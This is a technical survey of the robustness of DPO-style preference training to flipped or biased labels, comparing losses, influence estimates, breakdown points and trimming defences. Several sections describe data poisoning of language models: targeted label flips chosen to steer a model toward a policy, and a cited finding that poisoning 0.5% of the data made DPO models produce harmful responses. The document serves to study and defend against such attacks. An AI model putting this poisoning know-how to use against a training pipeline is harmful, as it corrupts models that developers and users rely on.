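In DPO, one wrong label usually has a limited effect on the trained model, but the effect does not shrink as the label becomes less plausible. A label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned gets about twice the gradient weight of a label on a pair the model has not yet learned to rank. Several newer losses give such labels almost no weight, even though some of them are correct.

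### The influence function of DPO

Suppose training has reached the parameters that minimise the average DPO loss, so the average gradient is zero. Now move a small share s of the data to a single preference pair z. The new minimum satisfies

(1 − s) · (average gradient over the original data) + s · (gradient of z) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to s, at s = 0, gives the influence function:

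IF(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z) = β · σ(−m) · H⁻¹ d

d = ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so a small gradient can move the parameters a long way in those directions.

The pair's weight, σ(−m), approaches but never exceeds 1 as the margin m becomes more negative. Fujisawa and colleagues used this to prove that DPO's influence function is bounded but not redescending. Their proof assumes that the Hessian has no flat directions and that the gradient of a response's log-probability has a maximum length. The second assumption is stronger than it looks, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Long responses can therefore have much longer gradients than short ones, and the bound has to cover the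 longest.

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and 90% of them choose A. DPO then converges to the margin m where σ(m) = 0.9, which is 2.20. The curvature of the loss (its Hessian) at that margin is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a label for B contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.9, so the influence of that label is −0.9/0.09 = −10. Replacing a random 1% of the labels with labels for B should therefore lower the margin by about 0.10, and the exact figure is 0.096. If 99% of annotators choose A, the influence is −100, because the loss is much flatter at the new margin while the gradient from a wrong label is almost the same.

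When all the labels agree, the DPO loss has no minimum, so training keeps raising the margin for as long as it runs. If one label in a hundred disagrees, the margin stops rising at 4.6.

Flipping a label differs slightly from adding a wrong one, because it also removes the correct label's contribution to the gradient. The correct label's contribution has weight σ(−m), and the flipped label's has weight σ(m) in the opposite direction. These weights sum to 1, so a flip changes the summed gradient by exactly βd, whatever the margin. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this fact to find and remove the pairs whose flip could affect training most.

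### Four variants of DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues also examined four variants of DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, which Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write as (m − 1/2)² in *PORT*. Conservative DPO assumes that each label is wrong with probability c and averages the losses for the given and opposite labels, with weight c on the opposite label. Robust DPO makes the same assumption but subtracts the weighted opposite loss, then rescales the result. Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust version, minimises −β′ times the logarithm of the average of σ(m)^(1/β′), where β′ is a separate setting.

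The table gives the pull of one label on its own margin under each loss. A positive pull raises the margin.

| Method | Pull on the margin | Limit for a strongly disputed label, with c = 0.2 and β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 1 |
| IPO | 1 − 2m | none |
| Conservative DPO | σ(−m) − c | 0.8 |
| Robust DPO | σ(−m) + c/(1 − 2c) | 1.33 |
| Dr. DPO | σ(m)^(1/β′) · σ(−m), divided by the average of σ(m)^(1/β′) | 0 |

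Only IPO puts no bound on the pull of a single label, so it is the counterpart of the ordinary mean. In practice it may be steadier than this suggests, because its target margin of 1/2 discourages the large margins at which a wrong label would do most harm. In the example with a hundred annotators, one dissenter lowers IPO's margin only from 0.50 to 0.49.

Robust DPO gives a wrong label a larger effect on the gradient than DPO does. If a share c of labels really is flipped at random, the extra contribution from correct labels outweighs that from wrong ones by just enough to restore the clean gradient on average. This correction removes the bias, but it requires knowing c and does not remove the influence of any single label.

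The last row of the table shows that Dr. DPO redescends. Minimising its formula, as printed by Fujisawa and colleagues, is the same as maximising the average of σ(m)^(1/β′), and one pair's pull on that average vanishes as its margin falls. Fujisawa and colleagues concluded instead that none of the five losses redescends and that Dr. DPO levels off at a non-zero constant, as DPO does. Their conclusion appears to hold only for the other four losses. Dr. DPO stops redescending when batches are very small, because in a batch of one the average cancels the extra factor and leaves the DPO weight.

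### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues proposed a loss called Hölder-DPO, which redescends by design. DPO in effect fits the model's preference probabilities to the data by minimising a KL divergence, which contains a logarithm and therefore penalises a confident mistake without limit. Hölder-DPO uses the density power divergence instead, which statisticians introduced in 1998 for contaminated data. It replaces the logarithm with powers of the probability. With p = σ(m), the loss for one pair is

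−(1 + γ) p^γ + γ p^(1+γ)

where γ is a positive setting, 2 by default. In the paper's influence function, the DPO weight σ(−m) gains a factor of σ(m)^γ, which falls to zero when the model strongly rejects the label.

The loss that the software minimises has a slightly different weight because the training code replaces the theory's integral over all possible pairs with an average over the training pairs. Each training pair therefore enters the loss twice. Differentiating the formula above gives a weight of γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)². The table compares the weights for γ = 2.

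| Margin | DPO | Hölder-DPO, influence function | Hölder-DPO, loss as trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.092 | 0.066 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.0003 |

Both Hölder-DPO weights redescend, meaning that they fall towards zero as the model disagrees more strongly with a label. The loss used in training gives the most weight to pairs on which the model is undecided, and less than a thousandth of that weight to a pair with a margin of −5.

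The guarantee also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the clean preferences exactly, and that at this setting the model gives the flipped labels very low probability. Wrong labels on near-ties violate the second assumption, because a model with the right preferences would still give them a probability close to one half. Annotators probably make many of their mistakes on such pairs, but those mistakes matter less because the two responses are about equally good.

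Fujisawa and colleagues mostly tested Hölder-DPO on data that suit these assumptions. In one experiment, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They discarded pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, trained on 10,000 of the rest and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every level of noise. They then trained two larger models on multilingual conversations with 40% of labels flipped, and GPT-4 judged the results against reference responses:

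| Loss | Win rate, Ministral-8B | Win rate, NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Dr. DPO comes second for both models, which fits the derivation above.

The trained model can also estimate the proportion of wrong labels and flag the pairs to which it gives the lowest probability. On the film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the default setting gave an estimate of only 24%, but 93% of the flagged pairs had flipped labels. With γ = 6, the estimate rose to 41% and the precision of the flags fell to 83%. On a cleaned-up version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, in which GPT-4 had rewritten poor responses, the estimates were close to the true proportions.

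On the original HH-RLHF data, the estimated share of wrong labels was about 25%, though the true share is unknown. Removing the flagged pairs improved every method, and ordinary DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the unfiltered data. However, many of the flagged pairs were not simple flips. Both responses supplied information that a model should refuse to give, so the annotator's choice between them may not have been a mistake.

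### Huberised and symmetric losses

The partially Huberised loss of Menon and colleagues, which puts a ceiling on the logistic loss in classification, offers a simpler route to the same property. DPO already applies the logistic loss to its margin, so the replacement carries over unchanged. Once the model gives a label a probability below 1/τ, the label's weight becomes

τ · σ(m) · σ(−m)

which approaches zero as the margin falls. With τ = 10, the loss treats a pair just as DPO does until the model gives its label a probability below 10%. At a margin of −5 the weight is 0.07, against 0.99 for DPO. Menon and colleagues tested their loss on classifiers and not on preference pairs, so its benefit for DPO is so far only a prediction.

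The product σ(m) · σ(−m) is also the slope of the sigmoid loss, σ(−m), which belongs to a family called symmetric losses. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K for every margin. If a share ε of labels flips at random, the expected loss becomes

(1 − ε) E[ℓ(m)] + ε E[K − ℓ(m)] = (1 − 2ε) E[ℓ(m)] + εK

so the same model minimises the loss on noisy and on clean data as long as ε is below one half. The factor 1 − 2ε is the catch. At 40% noise it is only 0.2, so the useful signal shrinks to a fifth and training needs far more pairs to find that minimum. Hölder-DPO belongs to this family too when γ is 2, because its loss then satisfies ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = −1.

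*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimising a symmetric loss ranks responses correctly but does not recover the size of the differences between their rewards. When annotators disagree on a single pair, DPO fits the share who chose each response. The sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, pushes the probability of the majority's choice toward 100%, regardless of the majority's size. In this respect it resembles the median, which also depends only on where the majority lies.

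Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, proposed an earlier compromise between the two. They added the sigmoid loss to the DPO loss with a weight α, which they set to 14. They kept some of the DPO loss because it leads to less extreme probabilities, which they thought might prevent discrimination against minorities. As a result, the weight of a disputed label never falls to zero, and at α = 14 it levels off at a quarter of its maximum.

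The next table shows this trade-off. The middle column shows how strongly a heavily disputed label influences the model. The last column shows the probability each loss assigns to the majority's choice when 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% the other. The ramp loss is a symmetric loss that produces no gradient for pairs with a margin above 1 or below −1.

| Loss | Pull at margin −5, relative to margin 0 | Probability learned from a 60–40 split |
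|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.99 | 60% |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.27 | 88% |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 10 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 2 | 0.03 | 75% |
| Sigmoid | 0.03 | 100% |
| Ramp | 0 | 73% |
| Hölder-DPO as trained, γ = 2 | 0.0007 | 100% |

Most of the losses that suppress disputed labels also make the model exaggerate a modest majority. With the partially Huberised loss, the developer chooses τ, and the model learns a probability of 100% for the majority preference when the minority share is at most 1/(1 + τ). That limit is a third for τ = 2 and 9% for τ = 10.

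Experiments with random label flips favour these losses over DPO. Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 60.3% to 55.5% and the sigmoid loss's from 63.3% to 60.7%. On HH-RLHF, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 2.5 points at the same flip rate. Robust DPO did no better than DPO, even when given the exact flip rate, which developers would not normally know.

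Besides changing the loss, the full ROPO method alternates between training and discarding the fifth of pairs with the highest loss, then generates new responses to the prompts from those pairs. When Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts, flipping 40% of labels lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 75.8% with ROPO and from 63.0% to 49.6% with DPO. On UltraFeedback they also tested the loss alone, which scored 1.4 points below DPO without added noise but 3.7 points above it at 40% noise.

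Random flips are the easiest kind of error for all these methods to handle. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover errors that depend on the responses, such as mistakes in comparing two responses of similar quality.

### Soft labels and token weights

DPO-PRO addresses a different problem, which is that the sigmoid loss exaggerates narrow majorities. The method, introduced in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), starts from soft labels, which record a probability q that one response is better, for example the share of annotators who chose it. Before each step, the algorithm shifts q by √(ρq(1 − q)) towards the response the model currently ranks lower, where ρ controls the size of the shift, and then applies the DPO loss to the shifted label. If q is 0.7, ρ is 0.1 and the model ranks the majority's choice higher,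 the shifted label is 0.56, so the model learns a weaker preference than the annotators expressed. A 60–40 split becomes 50–50.

The method does not protect against a wrong binary label, because when q is 0 or 1 the shift is zero and the method reduces to DPO.

DPO-PRO's results are mixed. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its win rate on UltraFeedback without added noise was 43.2% at its best setting, against 43.8% for DPO and 44.9% for Dr. DPO. It also trailed both at a noise level of 0.3. At 0.6 it led with 29.0%, against 27.0% for DPO and 25.5% for Dr. DPO, but most labels at that level favour the worse response, so a method can win by learning less from them. A second test, in which the model wrote reward functions for a public health programme, gives stronger evidence for DPO-PRO. It won 63.9% of comparisons at a noise level of 0.3, against 45.0% for DPO, although it trailed by 20 points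 without noise.

PORT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, weights individual tokens because a rejected response can contain good passages. They derived an approximately optimal weight that shrinks exponentially with the product of the probability that a label is wrong and the length of the token's gradient. Both quantities are hard to obtain, so PORT instead ranks all tokens in the batch by the probability that the model gives them, then compares the ranks of the tokens at the same position in the two responses. If the rejected token ranks much higher than the preferred one, that position gets less weight. The correlation between this difference in rank and the product it replaces was 0.45.

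With the published settings, the weights range from 1.1 to 2.0, so PORT cannot reduce a wrong label's weight to zero, and its influence function does not redescend. It still did well on HH-RLHF. With 20% of labels flipped, its win rate, as judged by GPT, was 68.5%, against 59.3% for DPO. With 40% flipped, it was 65.9%, against 53.4%. Some of this gain may be unrelated to noise, because the weights average roughly 1.5, which has much the same effect as raising β by half.

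### Measuring influence directly

Researchers can also estimate the influence of each label and remove the harmful ones. They usually measure the effect on the loss over a small set of trusted pairs:

influence on trusted loss = −(gradient of trusted loss)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training pair)

A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the trusted pairs. The Hessian is hard to invert because it has as many rows and columns as the model has trainable parameters. The following two studies make it smaller by training only a small set of added parameters, and they approximate its inverse. They study reward models, but these minimise the same logistic loss as DPO.

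Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made two biased versions of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, flipping 6.6% of labels to favour longer responses in one and 4.2% to favour flattering responses in the other. They then ranked all pairs by their influence on trusted pairs that did not share the bias. This ranking placed a randomly chosen biased pair above a randomly chosen ordinary pair 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Ranking by other scores, including the reward model's confidence in each label, did this about 60% of the time.

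That gap shows a weakness of redescending losses, which depend only on the model's confidence. If annotators consistently favour long answers, the model learns to favour them too. The biased labels then have positive margins, and no loss that depends only on the margin will suppress them. Influence estimates can detect such labels because the trusted pairs provide outside information. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from another dataset, the figure for length bias fell from 80% to 62%.

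Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels and asked reviewers to check the 100 pairs with the most harmful estimated influence on the concise trusted set. The reviewers judged 47 labels wrong and 38 correct, and called the other 15 pairs ties. Among 100 random pairs, 13 labels were wrong.

Pruning has so far brought only small gains. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Removing the 10% of pairs with the worst estimated influence raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. They also tried a score that takes less compute because it leaves out the Hessian. It was no better than chance at finding harmful pairs, but better than the full influence estimate at finding helpful ones.

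### When the disputed label is correct

A redescending loss cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that contradicts the model. Suppose 990 pairs in a dataset favour the more detailed answer, while ten pairs correctly favour a short answer to a yes-or-no question. If the model first learns that detail is good, the ten pairs may reach a margin of −4. Under DPO they would then pull as hard as 20 pairs at a margin of zero, and the model would probably learn the exception. Under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, all ten together would pull only a twentieth as hard as one pair at a margin of zero.

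The same applies to people whose preferences differ from the majority's. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority opinion as the truth and minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic content or following instructions, but inappropriate where the goal is to reflect a range of opinions.

One defence is that all margins start at zero, even for pairs whose labels contradict the reference model's tendencies, so no pair starts at a disadvantage. A rare correct label loses its influence only if the model learns a conflicting pattern from other pairs first. Early training therefore matters more than it does under DPO.

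A redescending loss can also have several minima, and the starting point then determines which one training reaches. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ. Six pairs have a margin of θ, and four pairs that contradict them have a margin of −5θ because their responses differ more. Under the sigmoid loss, a run that starts below 0.5 settles at θ = −0.5, where it satisfies the four pairs. A run that starts above 0.5 raises θ indefinitely and satisfies the six. DPO's loss has a single minimum in this example, so DPO settles at −0.31 from any starting point. In a neural network, DPO can have several minima too, but a redescending loss adds more.

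Statisticians often deal with this by starting a redescending estimate of a centre from the median, which is robust and has no such false solutions. The equivalent here would be to begin with ordinary DPO and switch to a redescending loss later. The analysis by Zhu and colleagues supports that order. They proved that when labels flip at random, giving the riskiest pairs slightly less weight reduces the gradient's bias if the flip rate exceeds the average of σ(−m) over correctly labelled pairs. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The average starts at 0.5, so the condition initially fails for any flip rate below one half, and Zhu and colleagues argue that lowering a pair's weight at that stage removes more correct signal than noise. With 30% of labels flipped, the condition holds once typical margins on correct pairs exceed about 0.85. Switching too late is also risky, because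 DPO eventually memorises the wrong labels and their margins turn positive.

Another option is to use the loss to find suspicious labels and let people decide whether to change them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that ROPO can discard a comparison but cannot reverse it, while a second annotator can do either. In the survey by Min and colleagues, automatically deleting the 100 most suspicious pairs would have removed 47 wrong labels along with 38 correct ones. Checking the pairs by hand would have corrected the 47 and kept the 38.

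## What share of corrupted comparisons can preference training withstand?

Given enough pairs, preference training can tolerate random label flips in almost half of its data, but flips chosen by an attacker can do serious damage at 1% or less. The influence function can't show this difference because it describes only the effect of tiny shares of bad data. The relevant measure is the breakdown point, which is the share of bad data an estimator can withstand. For models with many parameters, the breakdown point can be very low even when each observation has bounded influence.

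### Bounded influence with a low breakdown point

An estimator of the centre of a set of numbers needs little more than bounded influence to tolerate a large share of bad data. The mean can break down when just one of n values is bad, but the median and Huber's estimator break down only when about half are. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, note that the same is true of any M-estimator of a centre whose psi function is bounded and never decreases.

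Regression is harder because the inputs can be wrong too. *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) points out that least squares again has a breakdown point of 1/n, and that minimising absolute residuals does no better because it leaves leverage unlimited. The bounded-influence estimators of Krasker, Welsch and others limit leverage, but their breakdown point is at most 1/(p+1), where p is the number of coefficients. This limit is one third for a straight line and about 1% for 100 coefficients.

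Rousseeuw illustrated the problem with 30 points along a line of slope 1 and a cluster of 20 bad points off to one side. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47. Huber's estimator and two bounded-influence estimators gave almost the same line, because 40% of the points were bad and these estimators can withstand at most one third. His own method, which minimises the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum, gave a slope of 0.97.

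Label flips are milder than this because they leave the prompts and responses intact. Mizera and Müller studied regression in which only the outcomes can be wrong. For a straight line, the breakdown point of Huber's estimator then rises from 1/n to as much as one quarter, depending on how the inputs are spaced. With redescending losses that grow only logarithmically, the breakdown point can reach about one half. *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators* shows that these losses can reach one half even with corrupted inputs, if the estimator also gives extreme inputs less weight.

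### When bad data drive the estimate to zero

The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, which breaks down differently. Suppose a reward model scores responses as θ · φ, where φ is a list of features and θ the parameters. The probability that the first response is preferred to the second is then σ(θ · v), where v is the first response's features minus the second's. There are only two possible labels, so a bad label can't be arbitrarily large.

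*The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proved that if the original data have a finite ordinary logistic estimate, adding outliers can drive that estimate to zero but never to infinity. Two badly placed observations per slope coefficient are enough to drive it to zero, however large the dataset, so the breakdown point tends to zero as the data grow.

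We can see why in a Bradley-Terry model. A dataset could contain two copies of a comparison with an enormous feature difference, labeled in opposite ways. Unless θ is close to zero in the direction of that difference, the model gives one of the two labels a probability near zero, which makes the loss huge.

In a model with only one parameter, a single corrupted pair can be enough to ruin the estimate. Suppose 100 pairs have a feature difference of 1, and 90 of their labels favour the response with more of the feature. The estimate is 2.20. Now add one pair with the opposite label and a feature difference of L. The estimate falls to 1.39 when L = 10 and to practically zero when L = 100. If we clip each example's gradient at length 1, the estimate is 2.09 in both cases, because the extra pair's gradient is then no larger than that of an ordinary pair whose label has a very low probability under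 the model.

When the estimate collapses to zero, the reward model gives every response the same score, so the reward in RLHF does not push the language model away from its reference. The equivalent in DPO is a margin of zero on every pair, which is where training began. This failure is hard to notice because, as Croux and colleagues point out, the standard errors of a logistic estimate explode when it goes to infinity but not when it collapses to zero. The collapsed estimate looks like one fitted to data in which people had no clear preferences.

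As a remedy, they also tested deleting observations with extreme inputs before fitting. In simulations with 100 ordinary observations and 11 outliers, this estimator remained almost unbiased while the ordinary one failed.

Replacing good observations has a different effect from adding bad ones. Croux and colleagues cite a result by Christmann that replacing enough observations sends any sensible logistic estimator to infinity, because the resulting data no longer conflict. The number of replacements required depends only on how many of the original observations conflict with one another.

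A reversed preference is the outcome that matters most in preference training, and neither version of the breakdown point covers it. If a parameter changes from 2 to −2, it has gone neither to infinity nor to zero, but the model now prefers the worse response. To determine when this happens, we need to compare the bad examples' effect on the parameter with that of the good ones.

### What per-example clipping guarantees

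Per-example clipping limits this pull directly. Suppose someone replaces a share e of the training examples. Each clipped gradient has a length of at most c, so exchanging one for another changes it by at most 2c, which happens when the two point in opposite directions at full length. The other examples' gradients stay the same, so the average moves by at most

2ec

If 1% of examples are bad and each example's gradient is clipped at c = 1, the bad examples can shift a step by at most 0.02, no matter how extreme they are. With batch clipping, even one bad example in the batch can shift a step by up to 2c, which is 2 in this case.

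Flipping a DPO label changes the unclipped gradient by βd, where d is again the difference between the two log-probability gradients. With clipping, the size of the change is at most 2c or the length of βd, whichever is smaller.

A small shift can still reverse a step if the good examples mostly cancel each other out. Let the clipped gradients of the good examples average to a length of ac, where a is 1 if they all have full length and agree perfectly, and close to 0 if they point in all directions. The bad examples can outweigh them when ec > (1 − e)ac, which means

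e > a/(1 + a)

This gives one half when a = 1, but only 9% when a = 0.1.

The share of bad examples that training can withstand also depends on the number of parameters. In linear regression with inputs spread evenly over p directions, a can't exceed about 0.8/√p, even when the estimate is far from the truth and every gradient is at the clipping limit. Once bad examples exceed the corresponding share of the data, they can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. That share is 39% for two coefficients, 7% for 100 and 0.8% for 10,000. The bound of 1/(p+1) doesn't apply exactly here, because the older estimators adjust to the spread of the inputs, which bad inputs can distort. Language models have far more parameters, but their gradients are not spread evenly, so the share for a real training run has to be measured.

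The shift also accumulates, since the same bad examples return in every epoch and can push in the same direction each time. If the loss curves upward with a strength of at least μ in every direction, a gradient step with learning rate η shrinks the existing deviation by a factor of 1 − ημ, while the shifted gradient adds up to ηB, where B is the bound on the shift. After T steps the total deviation is at most

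(B/μ) · (1 − (1 − ημ)^T)

With B = 0.02, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01, the deviation is 0.19 after 100 steps, 1.26 after 1,000, and 2 in the long run. If errors of the same size pointed in a new random direction at each step, the deviation after 1,000 steps would typically be only about 0.04. A flatter loss raises the final deviation in proportion to 1/μ. In policy-gradient training, e can also grow as exploits spread.

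### Random flips, chosen flips and ordinary disagreement

A random flip reverses each label with the same probability e. If a share q of annotators prefers response A, the share of labels for A becomes

(1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(q − ½)

At e = ½ this is one half for every pair, whatever q was, so the labels carry no information about preference and no algorithm can learn from them. Below one half, the majority still prefers the same response in every pair, but by a smaller margin. A 90% majority with 30% of labels flipped becomes a 66% majority, and the margin that DPO learns falls from 2.20 to 0.66. Random flips therefore also pull the estimate toward zero.

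More data can compensate for the weaker signal. A flip rate of e multiplies the signal by 1 − 2e, so the number of pairs needed to detect it grows like 1/(1 − 2e)². For narrow majorities, that is about 6 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

When someone chooses which labels to flip, the overall share of flipped labels can be misleading. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs concern one subject, and all their labels agree. Flipping 51 of them, about 0.5% of the dataset, changes the majority on that subject. Flipping 30% of all labels at random would almost never do so. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to make DPO-trained models produce harmful responses.

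Ordinary Bradley-Terry noise is not corruption, because the model estimates the difference in reward between two responses from how often the lower-reward one wins. If annotators behave as the model assumes, these upsets make the estimate less precise but do not bias it when there are plenty of data.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model as the true reward and labelled 300,000 pairs of responses twice, once by always choosing the response with the higher reward and once by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model. Sampling chose the lower-reward response in 33.6% of pairs. They then trained small reward models on up to 300,000 pairs and used each model to select the best of many responses. The highest true reward that this selection could reach grew roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of training pairs, under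 both kinds of label. This formula explained about 95% to 96% of the variation with noisy labels and 97% to 99% without noise.

More than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are reportedly inconsistent. Some of that inconsistency may be ordinary disagreement about close comparisons, so the figure does not establish that 25% of the labels are corrupted in Huber's sense.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

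One defence against chosen flips is to remove the pairs whose labels an attacker would gain most from flipping. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) developed this idea for log-linear models, which give each response a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ). Training changes only θ, not the features ψ.

In such a model, d is the difference between the two responses' features, which stays constant during training. A flip therefore shifts the pair's gradient by the same vector, βd, at every step. The length of this vector, s, is the pair's impact score. Developers can compute s before training, and an attacker can't change it by flipping the label, because that only reverses the sign of d.

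Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. It makes no attempt to identify flipped labels. Like the remedy that Croux and colleagues tested for logistic regression, it targets leverage. Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives the pair with the rth highest score, for r up to K, a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

where τ controls how gradually the weights rise. In the main experiment K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the weights ran from 0.09 for the highest score to almost 1 for the last of the K pairs.

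The analysis splits the error in the average gradient into two parts. The clean bias is the error the defence would cause even if every label were correct, because it discards or downweights useful pairs. The surviving attack bias comes from flipped pairs that remain. For Trim-K with N pairs, the surviving attack bias is at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. The clean bias is at most Kδ/N plus the sum of the K highest scores divided by N.

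In ordinary DPO, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. The bound for Trim-K contains this same sum plus further terms, so the bounds alone do not show that trimming helps. Trimming can still help in practice because removing a pair usually shifts the gradient less than flipping it. Removal subtracts a gradient of length σ(−m) · s, which is half of s at a margin of zero and less once the model has learned the pair, while a flip shifts the gradient by all of s.

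Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit posts and replies, and flipped 30% of the labels. They measured the KL divergence between a model trained by DPO on clean labels and the model under test, over 100 candidate responses per prompt. A value of 0 means the defence fully recovered the clean model, but it doesn't measure the quality of the responses. Some versions add a penalty on the squared distance between θ and its starting point.

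| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
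| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. It removed every flipped label, and the remaining divergence of 0.018 was the same as after trimming clean data.

The targeted attack chose flips that would push the model toward a particular policy. Trim-K removed the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs, but only 42% of the flips were among them, so 27,768 flipped labels remained among 112,000 pairs. This lowered the flipped share from 30% to 25%, but the result was worse than with no defence. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement, cutting the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding trimming reduced it by only another 9%. The penalty adds curvature to the loss, which limits how far a persistent shift can accumulate, but it also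 holds the model back when the labels are clean.

Robust DPO was designed for random flips and was given the true flip rate. It had the best result for random flips and the worst for targeted ones. Dr. DPO, whose loss is redescending, also did very badly against targeted flips. Yang and colleagues suggest that once the model has begun to fit the attacked labels, the correct labels that oppose them have high losses, so Dr. DPO gives the correct labels less weight. WDPO, a method for changes in the population of annotators, had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack, but its divergence stayed at about 0.1 in every condition, including on clean data.

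### Assuming too many or too few flips

Both trimming methods need K, an upper limit on the number of flips, which developers rarely know. The guarantee no longer applies if K is too low, and the method discards good data unnecessarily if K is too high. With no flips and K set to 48,000, Trim-K ended with a divergence of 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K with 0.007. In the versions with the penalty, removing random pairs instead of high-scoring ones caused less harm on clean data, which suggests that high-scoring pairs are especially informative.

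Yang and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. They fixed a targeted attack at 20% of the labels and varied K from 0 to 32% of the data. Without the penalty, a larger K generally gave worse results. On HH-RLHF, for example, Trim-K's divergence rose from 0.082 to 0.110, although only the largest K satisfied the guarantee. With the penalty, K made little difference, and every setting beat undefended DPO.

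The penalty can do more harm than a small attack it is meant to defend against. With 5% of labels flipped in the Reddit data, ordinary DPO had a divergence of 0.015, compared with 0.030 for all three methods that use the penalty. A developer who doesn't expect a large attack may therefore do better without the penalty.

The theory does not cover ordinary fine-tuning, where d changes as the model learns and scores calculated at the start of training go out of date. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained a network with only eight hidden units on fixed text features. Against a targeted attack on 30% of labels, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with the penalty and Trim-K. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the 0.115 to 0.106.

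### Guarantees for random and arbitrary corruption

The share of corrupted comparisons that preference training can withstand in theory differs greatly between random and arbitrary corruption. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed random flips for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. They assumed that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each preferred answer, and that training stops after a limited number of steps, as fine-tuning usually does. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the model ranks almost no new pairs wrongly until the flip rate nears one half. The gap between one half and the flip rate at which errors start to rise shrinks roughly like √(log N/N), where N is the number of training pairs, so quadrupling N about halves the gap. At a flip rate of exactly one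 half, the model ranks half of new pairs wrongly on average.

Their experiments with Llama models followed this pattern. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates on a dataset whose two clusters were far apart than on one whose clusters were closer. The clusters depend on the model as well as the data. An instruction-tuned model separated them better than the base model of the same size, and was also more robust to noise.

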